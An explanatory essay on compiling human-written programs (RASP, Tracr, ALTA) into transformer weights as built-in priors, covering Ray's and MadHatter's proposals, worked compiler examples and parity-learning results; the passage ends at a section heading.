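# Compiling Human-Written Programs into Transformer Weights as a Source of Built-In Priors

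## Writing part of a network before it is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In almost every language model, the weights start random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. People can also work out some of the weights before training. They write a short program, such as one that copies a word from earlier in a text, and a compiler converts it into weights that carry out the program. A set of weights produced this way is called a compiled component.

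A compiled component can be a complete small network that is never trained. A more ambitious idea is to put one inside a larger network and then train that network, so that the rest forms around it. The hope is that the finished network will use the written part and be easier to understand or better behaved as a result.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, or list of numbers. Every layer then reads from and adds to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

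In the post *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, the pseudonymous writer MadHatter works through several examples of hand-chosen weights. MadHatter names the directions in the vector space, so that the vector for "apple" is the sum of the apple, noun and singular directions. One example is an attention head (one of the units that work side by side in an attention layer) for telling "She saw a red apple" from the ungrammatical "She saw a red". The head marks an adjective as "licensed" when the adjective has a noun to modify.

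An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores each query against every key by taking their dot product, turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and outputs an average of the values weighted by those proportions. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. In MadHatter's head, the query at "red" scores 1 against the key at "apple" and 0 against everything else. MadHatter multiplies the scores by a large constant, so nearly all the attention goes to "apple". The value there is the "licensed" direction, and the head adds it to the residual stream at "red".

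In the sentence without a noun, no key matches the query at "red", so all six scores are equal and softmax spreads the attention evenly. Two of the six positions, "saw" and "red" itself, have "licensed" as their value, so "red" would wrongly receive a third of the mark. A positional term prevents this by pointing each adjective at the next token, which here is an end-of-sentence marker with an empty value. MadHatter leaves that term out of the worked example as unnecessary, but by the post's own numbers the head needs it, and small mistakes like this are a good reason to want a compiler.

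A feed-forward layer computes ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the vector at one position, the W's are weight matrices, the b's are constant offsets (usually counted among the weights), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a layer can compute simple logic. A commenter on the post pointed out that it can compute an OR as ReLU(apple + banana) − ReLU(apple + banana − 1), which equals 1 when either fruit or both are present and 0 when neither is. It can compute an AND as ReLU(cherry + durian − 1), which equals 1 only when both are present.

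### What training leaves open

Initialization is the choice of starting weights. Training then adjusts them by gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats this a huge number of times. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. At any stage, a developer can freeze some weights so that training doesn't change them.

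Training data rarely determine what a network should do on every input. Suppose a network has to learn whether a string of brackets is balanced from five examples: `()`, `(())` and `()()`, which are balanced, and `(()` and `())`, which are not. Two rules fit all five. The first accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The second reads from left to right, keeps track of the nesting depth, and accepts the string if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. The first rule accepts the new string `)(` and the second rejects it, and the five examples give no reason to prefer either answer.

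A network's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour one of these solutions over the other. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that somebody writes down. A neural network's prior instead comes from the combination of its architecture, training procedure and starting weights, and people mostly find out what it is by training networks and examining the results.

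Even random starting weights can matter a good deal. *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* (2024) froze the middle of randomly initialized transformers and trained only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The resulting models could do tasks such as modular addition and bracket checking. The frozen middle could already perform useful computations, and training only had to learn how to use them.

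A compiled component would be a deliberate version of the same thing. Someone who wanted the depth rule could write a depth counter into the network before training. If gradient descent can reduce the error faster by using the counter than by learning to compare totals from scratch, the trained network may well reject `)(`, but it may also ignore the counter.

### Ray's proposal

Alex Ray, an alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), described a general form of this idea in a short post, *Hacking the Transformer Prior*. The post seems to date from around spring 2022, judging by the entries near it in *All of A Ray's Comments + Replies*, a list of Ray's comments on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site. Ray suggested that some alignment failures may be highly likely under neural networks' default prior. Ray proposed studying those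 failures and also looking for ways to change the prior so that training produces models that are more aligned, or at least more interpretable.

Ray programs better with a good library of utility functions, meaning small helper routines, and wanted to give a network the same advantage. Trained transformers tend to develop induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. For example, if "Alex" came before "Ray" earlier in a text and "Alex" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Ray". Ray regarded such circuits as utility functions that networks learn for themselves, and asked whether people could supply them ready-made.

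In this experiment, researchers first write a set of utility functions, including induction heads, in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. Rush and Weiss write in *Thinking Like Transformers* that every RASP program "compiles down to a specific Transformer". The researchers then train a language model in which a small fraction of the weights start out as those functions and the rest are initialized normally. Finally, they study how the model learns to use the functions, and whether the functions change if they aren't frozen. Tracr, the compiler that made the first step routine, came out only in 2023.

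Ray hoped to turn this into a loop in which researchers study trained transformers to see which functions they implement, write their own versions by hand, initialize a new transformer with all of them, and train it. Each round would replace more of the learned network with code that people understand. If the network eventually consisted entirely of human-written functions, Ray thought it would probably be an "Ontologically Transparent Machine", a machine whose concepts people can read because people wrote them.

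The proposal is a sketch, and it assumes that researchers can recognise the functions in a trained network well enough to rewrite them. This is still difficult in 2026, and the loop will stall on any function they cannot recognise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope. The paper explains that this is hard because networks pack many circuits into the same weights, so a single neuron contributes to several features and does so differently in different contexts.

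In an exchange with Ray about legible AI in general, Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, said that a capable system needs a world-model holding terabytes of facts like "tires are usually black". He said people could write such a model by hand, as the Cyc project tried to do, but a learning algorithm is much more likely to produce it, and its contents would then be unlabeled. He added that a system able to invent things will need concepts no human has had yet. Ray conceded that insisting on legible reasoning would make a system much less capable, but thought a compact world-model might be enough if it held few facts and could look things up in a library. Byrnes's objection is strong against the end point of the loop but much weaker against the first experiment, which needs only a few common routines and leaves everything else to training.

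### A sceptic who had written the weights

MadHatter hard-coded whole models before thinking much about training them. An earlier post, *Teaser*, lists the results: English-to-French translation on about 150 sentences, grammaticality classification on a couple of hundred, and some simple sentiment analysis. MadHatter used no gradient descent and began the work before RASP was published. The grammaticality classifier was 1,800 lines long. MadHatter thought that understanding a language model in this much detail could help alignment, and that better tools would let the method scale.

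One reader of *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* objected that researchers had spent decades writing rules for natural language by hand, and that the field had concluded that some learning from data is necessary. The reader asked whether MadHatter could add learning without losing interpretability. MadHatter listed several options but had tried none of them. The first, which was very close to Ray's experiment, was to add some random noise to the hard-coded weights and train from there in the usual way. MadHatter thought this "doesn't really help with interpretability or alignment" but might help performance, and marked the uncertainty about performance with three question marks.

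The other options gave a person more control over the weights. Gradient descent could adjust only the vectors behind the named directions, leaving the rules that connect them as written. It could also be used to find candidate rules for a person to add by hand, which would be slow. Or a person could start with a strong trained transformer and replace each part with a hand-written equivalent once they understood it. This last option is roughly Ray's loop without the retraining, and MadHatter expected it to be very difficult.

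MadHatter gave no reason for the doubt about noise and retraining, but one possible reason is that the names on the directions mean something only because a person chose every weight that touches them. Once gradient descent can change all of those weights, the names are only guesses about what the network does. A commenter under *Teaser* had hand-coded a network that followed the optimal policy in a small grid-world task, but gradient descent later found a very different algorithm for the same task. The hand-written network only had to rank the best action first, so its estimates for rival actions were often very close. The training objective pushed the estimates apart, although this didn't change which action was best. The trained network apparently didn't start from the hand-written one, so it isn't evidence of what training does to written weights. It does show that a training objective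 can reward differences that the programmer never cared about, and a written component would be under the same pressure.

Ray and MadHatter were disagreeing about an experiment that neither had run.

### Three jobs for a compiled component

People want compiled components for different reasons, and success at one job is poor evidence about another.

One use of a compiled network is to test interpretability methods. Researchers who try to work out the mechanism inside a trained network usually have no known answer to check against. Ray complained that it is easy to see signal in noise, with "never certainty that the thing you're looking for is actually there", and suggested competitions in which organisers plant something in a model for others to find. A compiled network's mechanism is already known, because it is the program. According to a comment under *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*,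 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah did something similar by hand. In an image network, Olah replaced neurons that looked like curve detectors with handwritten curve detectors. Interpretability methods gave qualitatively similar results on both, and the handwritten neurons recovered about 60% of the accuracy that the network lost when Olah removed the originals. A component used this way needs no further training, but it must resemble trained networks closely enough that methods that work on it also work on them.

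A component meant as a prior must change which solution training finds. This can be tested by training two networks with the same data, size and training budget, only one of which starts with the component, and comparing them on cases the training data leaves ambiguous, such as `)(`. A third network should start with the same weights in scrambled order, because unusual starting weights can affect training whatever program they encode. Faster learning would be useful, but it would not show that the component made training more likely to find the intended solution.

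The most demanding use of a compiled component is as a behavioural constraint, a rule that the model must not break. The rule has to hold not just on average but also on inputs chosen to break it, and after fine-tuning meant to remove it. The rest of the network must also have no way around it. Ray argued that a model that can combine concepts can rebuild a forbidden one from permitted ones. For example, a ban on stories in which a knife injures a person still has to allow knives, cutting and people. Ray's argument was aimed at adversarial training, the practice of hunting for a model's failures and training against them, but a compiled filter that detects one internal representation of harm would face the same problem.

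### Three meanings of survival

Reports that a written component "survived" training can mean quite different things.

They can mean that the weights stayed the same. This is easy to check by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, and freezing the weights guarantees it. But weights can change a great deal without changing the function they compute. In the feed-forward formula above, doubling W₁ and b₁ and halving W₂ changes every non-zero number in those three but leaves the output exactly the same, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z).

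They can mean that the computation can still be recovered. For the bracket network, a researcher would show that the current depth can still be read from the component's internal values, at every position and on strings that were not in its training data. This test allows for rescaled or rearranged weights, but it does not establish that the rest of the network uses the depth.

Or they can mean that the output still depends on the computation, which requires an intervention to test. The researcher overwrites the depth with a different number and checks whether the verdict on the string changes as the program predicts. Deleting the component is a cruder test, since a network may get worse after losing almost any part, including one that training has repurposed.

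A compiled component's weights can stay the same, and its computation can remain fully recoverable, even if the model's output does not depend on it. For example, a developer might freeze a compiled induction head, but the model might learn other induction heads during training and rely on those instead.

A prior does not strictly need to survive training in any of these senses. A depth counter could steer early training towards the depth rule and then disappear as other weights took over its work, and the finished network would still reject `)(`. A behavioural constraint requires the output to depend on the rule wherever the rule applies. Ray's loop requires both recovery and dependence, because a person can read the finished network as a program only if the written functions still compute what their author wrote and the network still uses them.

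## How a program is turned into transformer weights

A compiler automates what MadHatter did by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name, built at Google DeepMind, that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to DeepMind's guide to the code, the compiler computes the weights directly, without training by gradient descent.

### RASP's operations

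A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A program builds further variables from these, and the last one is its output.

An elementwise operation computes the value at each position from other values at the same position. For example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] on "hello", and `tokens == "l"` gives [0, 0, 1, 1, 0], with 1 for true and 0 for false. Feed-forward layers also work on each position separately, so the compiler implements elementwise operations in them.

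Moving information between positions takes two operations. The first, `select`, compares a variable of keys with a variable of queries and produces a selector, a grid with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. An entry is 1 if that key and that query meet a stated condition and 0 if they don't. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the keys are [0, 1, 2], the queries are [1, 0, 2] and the condition is that the key is less than the query:

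| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second operation, `aggregate`, takes a selector and a variable and averages the values that each row of the selector selects. If the variable is [10, 20, 30], the result is [10, 0, 15]. The first row selects only the 10. The second selects nothing, so RASP returns 0. The third selects 10 and 20, which average to 15.

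A `select` and an `aggregate` together make one attention head. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) treats `select` as the dot product between queries and keys, and `aggregate` as the weighting and averaging of values. When each row selects exactly one position, `aggregate` copies the value at that position. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) reverse a string this way in *Thinking Like Transformers*, the paper that introduced RASP. Their selector matches each position to the one equally far from the other end.

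The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the 1s in each row of a selector. If the selector matches each letter with its identical copies, the widths on "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. An attention head can only average, so it cannot count directly. RASP computes the length of an input by averaging a variable that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average over n positions is 1/n, which an elementwise operation inverts to get n. Tracr computes `selector_width` in a similar way, using an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

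### From the program to a set of layers

The main example in Lindner and colleagues computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks the x's. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, the program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Compiling the program also requires choosing a vocabulary (here the letters a, b, c and x) and a maximum length (here five positions).

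Tracr first traces the program into a graph. It works backwards from the output, making a node for each operation and an arrow for each dependency. In this graph, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, `indices` leads to `prevs`, and `is_x` and `prevs` both lead to `frac_prevs`.

The compiler then infers which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length are finite and every operation is deterministic. `tokens` has four possible values, `indices` has five, and `is_x` is either 0 or 1. According to Lindner and colleagues, the inferred set includes every value that occurs and may include some that don't. The released code, however, can miss values. For an average of 0s and 1s over at most five positions, it lists 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, omitting 2/3, the correct answer at the end of x x a. The omission doesn't affect this program, because no later step depends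 on the list, but a step that looked up a result for each listed fraction could mistake 2/3 for a neighbouring one.

Tracr needs the values to store the variables. A categorical variable gets one direction in the residual stream for each possible value. At any position, the direction for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0, which makes a one-hot vector. A numerical variable gets a single direction, which holds the number itself. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical, as with `is_x` and `frac_prevs` in this program.

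Each encoding suits a different operation. Values to be averaged must be encoded as numbers. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, but averaging their one-hot vectors gives half of "1" and half of "3", which doesn't represent any value. Keys and queries must be categorical. One-hot vectors give the attention head a separate weight for every pair of key and query values, so it can store any condition as a table. With plain numbers, the score could only be a combination of products, which can't express a sharp condition like "no greater than".

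Next, Tracr converts each node separately. Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks, and each `aggregate`, together with its selector, becomes an attention head. A feed-forward block with a categorical input works as a lookup table. If it has two categorical inputs, it first computes one hidden value for each pair of possible values, using the AND formula ReLU(x + y − 1) from the fruit example. It then looks up the result for the pair that is present. A function of a letter and a position would need 4 × 5 = 20 hidden values here.

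For numerical inputs, the block approximates the function with steep steps. The expression ReLU(100(x − t)) − ReLU(100(x − t) − 1) is 0 when x is below t and 1 when x is more than 0.01 above it. A layer can add up steps of different heights to give a chosen output for each expected input. Larger multipliers make the steps steeper, but according to comments in the code, very large ones cause numerical errors.

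Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. A transformer alternates attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention, and each block must come after everything it depends on. Tracr uses the longest path from the input to each node to choose its layer. The attention head for `frac_prevs` needs `is_x`, which is computed by a feed-forward block, so the head goes in the second attention layer. Tracr fills the first attention layer and the feed-forward layer after the head with no-ops, which add zero to the residual stream. The finished model has four layers, including these two no-ops.

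This layout is larger than necessary. Lindner and colleagues use rules of thumb because finding the best arrangement is a hard combinatorial problem, and they say the result is correct but sometimes suboptimal. The fraction program doesn't need its feed-forward layer. The input already has a direction that is 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, so a head that averaged this direction would give the answer in a single attention layer.

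A longer program can use the empty places. Another example in the paper runs the fraction program on opening brackets and on closing brackets, then subtracts the closing fraction from the opening fraction. In the compiled model, both fractions are computed in parallel and Tracr puts the subtraction in the last feed-forward layer, so the model still has four layers. Its output is the nesting depth from the earlier bracket example divided by the number of tokens so far. This is negative exactly when the depth is, so it is enough to apply the depth rule.

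After assigning the layers, Tracr builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own directions that no other variable can use anywhere in the network. Up to this point, it works in Craft, an intermediate language with named directions much like MadHatter's. Finally, it replaces the names with row and column numbers, merges blocks that share a layer, and writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer implementation.

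### The fraction program in numbers

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve directions hold the input. In the released code, six of these stand for tokens: the four letters, a padding token that fills out short inputs, and a beginning-of-sequence token that must start every input. Five more stand for the positions 0 to 4, and one always holds 1, which lets the layers add constants. The other two directions hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

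After all four layers have run on x a c x, the residual stream looks like this, with a column for each position ("start" is the beginning-of-sequence token):

| Direction | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| token b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| token c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| token x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| start token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| padding token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
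| position 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| position 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first twelve rows are there from the beginning, and the other two start at zero. The first attention layer is a no-op. The feed-forward layer after it fills in `is_x` using only one hidden value. Its first matrix, W₁, has a 1 in the row for token x and zeros elsewhere, so the hidden value is 1 at an x and 0 at any other token. The second matrix, W₂, has a 1 in the column for `is_x`, which adds the hidden value to that direction.

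The second attention layer does the averaging. Its queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so two of the head's matrices can be multiplied into a single one, W_QK, and the score between positions i and j is then xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual vectors at those positions. W_QK has 14 rows for the query's directions and 14 columns for the key's. All its non-zero entries are in this part:

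| Query direction | position 0 | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 | position 4 | start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| position 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The triangle is the selector `prevs`, with each 1 multiplied by 100. The 50 gives every query the same score against the start token, because the constant direction is 1 at every position. A second combined matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies and where it writes the result. Its single 1 carries the average of `is_x` into `frac_prevs`.

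The scores, the attention after softmax and the output are then as follows. Each list runs over the start token, x, a, c and x, and the attention is rounded:

| Query | Scores | Attention | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| x | 50, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | 50, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 50, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
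| x | 50, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, two of the four selected tokens are x's, so the output is 1/4 + 1/4. The final feed-forward layer is a no-op, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` direction.

### The multiplier and the start token

RASP's selectors are all-or-nothing, but softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention. It makes each token's share proportional to e raised to its score, so only the differences between scores matter. If Tracr left out the multiplier, selected tokens would score 1, unselected ones 0 and the start token 1/2. An unselected token would then get more than a third as much attention as a selected one, and the output on x a c x would be about 0.50, 0.41, 0.34, 0.43. With a multiplier of 10, the second value rises to 0.498. With Tracr's default of 100, the start token's share at "a" is about 10⁻²², too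 small to affect the result in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The multiplier doesn't help when a row selects nothing, because all the scores are then 0. Softmax spreads the attention evenly, and the head behaves as though it had selected everything. In the earlier example with 10, 20 and 30, the middle answer would be 20 instead of 0. The same fault let MadHatter's head mark an adjective that had no noun.

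Tracr fixes this by giving the start token a score of 1/2 before multiplication. If any real token scores 1, the start token gets almost no attention. If all the real tokens score 0, the attention goes to the start token, which adds nothing to the result. Every letter in the fraction program selects at least itself, so only the start token's own row depends on this fix. Lindner and colleagues chose this method for practical reasons, but note that trained transformers sometimes do something similar.

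The start token also makes counting possible. To compute `selector_width`, Tracr raises the start token's score to 1, the same as a selected token's. The attention head then averages a variable that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, so with w selected tokens the average is 1/(1 + w). For either "l" in "hello", there are two selected letters plus the start token, so the head returns 1/3 and the feed-forward layer computes 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2.

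Large counts are harder, because 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001. The weights a transformer needs for this operation grow linearly with input length, according to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023).

The paper's sorting program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted list. A second attention head then moves the token there. The printed listing uses ≤ where the explanation has "smaller". With ≤, every token would count itself and land one place too far along, so the comparison should be a strict <.

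### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Compiled weights are mostly zeros, whereas gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. For the fraction program, W_QK, W_OV, W₁ and W₂ have 420 entries in total, and 19 of them are nonzero.

A compiled model also keeps each variable in its own directions, aligned with the entries of the residual vector, so anyone with the list of names can read `is_x` from the thirteenth entry. In a trained network, many features have overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues say the compiled layout is unrealistic and makes the models too easy to interpret. They suggest rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match, which leaves the output unchanged but hides the variables from direct inspection. They also suggest compressing the stream into fewer directions, which they tried with gradient descent.

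Giving each token and position its own direction requires a large residual stream. The fraction program needs 14 directions to calculate a single number, and most of them represent the alphabet and the positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the input alone would need more than 51,000 directions, whereas the residual streams of trained language models have a few thousand dimensions, or perhaps tens of thousands. The triangle in W_QK would have about half a million entries.

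Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, whereas most trained transformers use it or something close to it. In its usual form, layer normalization shifts and rescales each residual vector before a layer uses it, so that the entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This would distort numerical variables. In the table above, `frac_prevs` is 1/2 at both "a" and the second "x". After normalization, it would become about 0.61 at "a" and 0.40 at "x", because the second vector has an extra 1 in `is_x`. Anyone putting a compiled component inside an ordinary language model has to deal with this.

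The large multiplier also affects training. The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is practically zero when a is close to 0 or 1. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal to attend to a token the program left out. The split among selected tokens is much less stable. At "a", the two selected tokens share the attention equally only because both scores are exactly 100. If training raised the score of the "x" by one per cent, to 101, the split would become 73 to 27 and the output would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. So a compiled head could keep selecting the same tokens but stop averaging them equally quite early in training.

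The no-op layers have the opposite problem. If all the weights in a feed-forward layer are zero, the gradient for W₁ is zero because W₂ is zero, and the gradient for W₂ is zero because the hidden values are zero. Training can then change only the constant that the layer adds to its output. Some random noise would be enough for such a layer to start learning, which is a reason, unrelated to the program, for MadHatter's suggestion of adding noise first.

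Lindner and colleagues describe their compiled models as weights that training could also find in principle. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the original work on RASP compared the attention in its programs with the attention of transformers trained on the same tasks and found that the similarity varied by task, with only a partial match for string reversal.

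### What Tracr cannot compile

The main RASP feature missing from Tracr is combining selectors with "and", "or" and "not". A single "and" would be possible, because a head can add the scores of two selectors. Tokens that meet both conditions would then score 2 and all others at most 1, so a start token with a score of 3/2 would separate them.

"Or" is harder because a token that meets one condition should get the same attention as a token that meets both, but after multiplication their scores are 100 and 200, so the second token gets all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of matrix avoids this when the two selectors read separate variables, except under some very restricted conditions. Chaining operations also fails, because the scores from an "and" are no longer just 0 and 1.

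A programmer can avoid the problem by building a variable whose values are pairs and then using an ordinary selector on it. This works for any combination, but two variables with 100 values each become one with 10,000. Tracr does not do this rewriting automatically, partly because the number of values grows so quickly and partly because the pairs need extra feed-forward blocks, so a selector in the program would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head.

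Sometimes a different program can do the same task more efficiently. For example, the original RASP program for sorting a list with repeated values uses an "or" to break ties. The Tracr version instead adds a small multiple of each token's position to its value, so that no two values are equal.

The remaining restrictions mostly concern the two encodings:

- `tokens`, `indices` and all keys and queries must be categorical.
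- A categorical `aggregate` can copy a value from one position but can't average several different ones.
- A numerical `aggregate` can average only 0s and 1s in the released code, so Tracr would reject the example with 10, 20 and 30 even though it is valid RASP.
- A feed-forward step with two numerical inputs can add or subtract multiples of them, but can't multiply them together.

Tracr catches most violations when it compiles the program. It can't catch a categorical `aggregate` that selects several different values, because this may depend on the input. When this happens, the compiled model gives wrong answers without warning. The code includes a separate check that runs the program on a sample input to look for such cases.

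RASP programs also assume that every position can attend to the whole input, whereas most language models let a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile programs for either kind of attention. With the restricted kind, the fraction program no longer needs its triangular attention pattern, because the architecture already hides later tokens. But the usual RASP definition of length stops working, because only the last position can attend to the whole input.

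Other limits come from RASP itself. A RASP program produces a definite value at each position, while a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Many circuits researchers have found in trained models work by raising the probability of some tokens and lowering that of others, and Lindner and colleagues say that RASP currently cannot express this kind of computation. This matters for Ray's proposal because a compiled induction head could identify the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, but something outside the program would have to determine how much that should change the model's prediction.

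Tracr also compiles only closed programs, which specify everything the network computes. Later languages relax some of these limits. *ALTA* adds loops, and Cajal is meant for compiling one part of a network and training the rest. Tracr's restrictions were mild for the tasks in the original RASP paper, since Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all of them after rewriting a few.

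## Which programs can be compiled and which ones training finds by itself

Compiling a program into weights shows that a transformer can run it, but not that gradient descent would find those weights or equivalent ones. If training reliably finds an algorithm from ordinary data, compiling it in advance saves some computing time and puts it in a known place, but hardly changes what the network learns, so the best candidates for a compiled prior are algorithms that a transformer can run but doesn't learn through training.

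### Loops in ALTA

Tracr gives each step of a program a fixed place in the stack of layers, so a program can't repeat a step more times for longer inputs. The language described in *ALTA*, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this limit by using the same weights in every layer, so that each pass through the shared layer is one iteration of a loop.

An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and a feed-forward function. For each head, the programmer names the query, key and value variables and the variable that stores the result. A head selects the positions whose key equals the query. The feed-forward function is ordinary Python code that updates the variables at one position. The programmer can also name a variable that marks when a position has finished, so that the number of passes depends on the input.

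The paper's main example computes parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Every position has a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a "done" flag, which starts on at the first position only. Two heads fetch the bit and the flag from the position to the left. If a position isn't done but its left neighbour is, it sets its bit to 1 if the two bits differ and to 0 if they match, then marks itself done. On the input 1 0 1, the parity bits change like this:

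| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last bit is 0, so the number of 1s is even. An input of N bits takes N − 1 passes.

ALTA's compiler turns the feed-forward function into a list of if-then rules and needs one hidden value per rule. Tracr's lookup tables need one for every combination of input values, which soon becomes impractical. A full table for recognising a vocabulary of 1,000 five-letter words would need 26⁵ entries (nearly 12 million), while ALTA needs 1,000 rules.

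This makes much larger programs practical. One program adds two numbers of any length in N + 2 passes, where N is the number of digits in the longer number. The compiled network made no mistakes on a sample of sums with up to 50 digits. Another program solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways. The program groups the words into a tree of phrases, then walks through the tree and writes out the actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network has fewer than 2,000 hidden values in its feed-forward layer. It answers every SCAN example correctly, although the longest ones need up to 512 layers.

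*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* also compiles if-then rules, from a symbolic language called PSL (Production System Language).

### Learning parity with and without the intermediate steps

The ALTA paper then tests whether transformers can learn these algorithms. It uses three parity programs. Two walk along the string as above, one finding the left neighbour by its position number and the other looking one place to the left. The third, Sum + Modulo, counts the 1s with an attention head and looks up whether the total is odd, which takes a single layer. All three compile to networks with 100% accuracy.

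For learning, the researchers used training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40. In the version with intermediate supervision, they ran each program on the training strings and recorded every variable before and after each layer. They then trained the feed-forward layer to reproduce these records, and compiled the rest of the network. The results depended on the program:

| Program | What the trained network did on longer strings |
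|---|---|
| Walk using position numbers | Failed, because training never reached the weights for later positions |
| Walk looking one place left | Generalized to all the lengths tested |
| Sum + Modulo | Worked only if the string had no more 1s than the training strings had |

Without intermediate supervision, the networks saw only the strings and the correct answers. The researchers tried several kinds of transformer, and all behaved like Sum + Modulo. A network with shared layers and enough passes could in theory have learned the walk that works at every length, but none did. On SCAN, transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalized poorly, and adding layers didn't help.

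The parity walk is an algorithm that a transformer can run but doesn't learn from answers alone. The reason is less clear, because the networks with intermediate supervision also had compiled attention, while the others had to learn theirs. Either difference could explain the gap. The most useful control for judging compiled priors would be a network with compiled attention but no intermediate supervision.

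The results are evidence against the idea that transformers tend to learn programs with fewer rules. After the researchers removed everything not needed for the training data, the successful walk had 7 rules and Sum + Modulo had 31, but ordinary training favoured the behaviour of Sum + Modulo. Training seems to have favoured the algorithm that needs the fewest layers.

*ALTA* also has a theorem about when training data determine a set of rules. The paper calls a set of rules minimal for some data if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on those data. The training objective combines the error in reproducing the recorded steps with a penalty on large weights. If the rules are minimal, the compiled feed-forward weights are a local optimum in the limited sense that a small change to any single weight makes this objective worse. If the rules aren't minimal, this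 fails for at least one weight.

This is a problem for compiled priors, because further training can erase the parts of a program that the data don't cover, and those parts are the main reason to compile it. For example, if someone compiles Sum + Modulo and continues training on strings with at most 20 ones, no training example uses the rule that 21 is odd. The weight penalty can then remove that rule without increasing the training error.

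### The RASP-L conjecture

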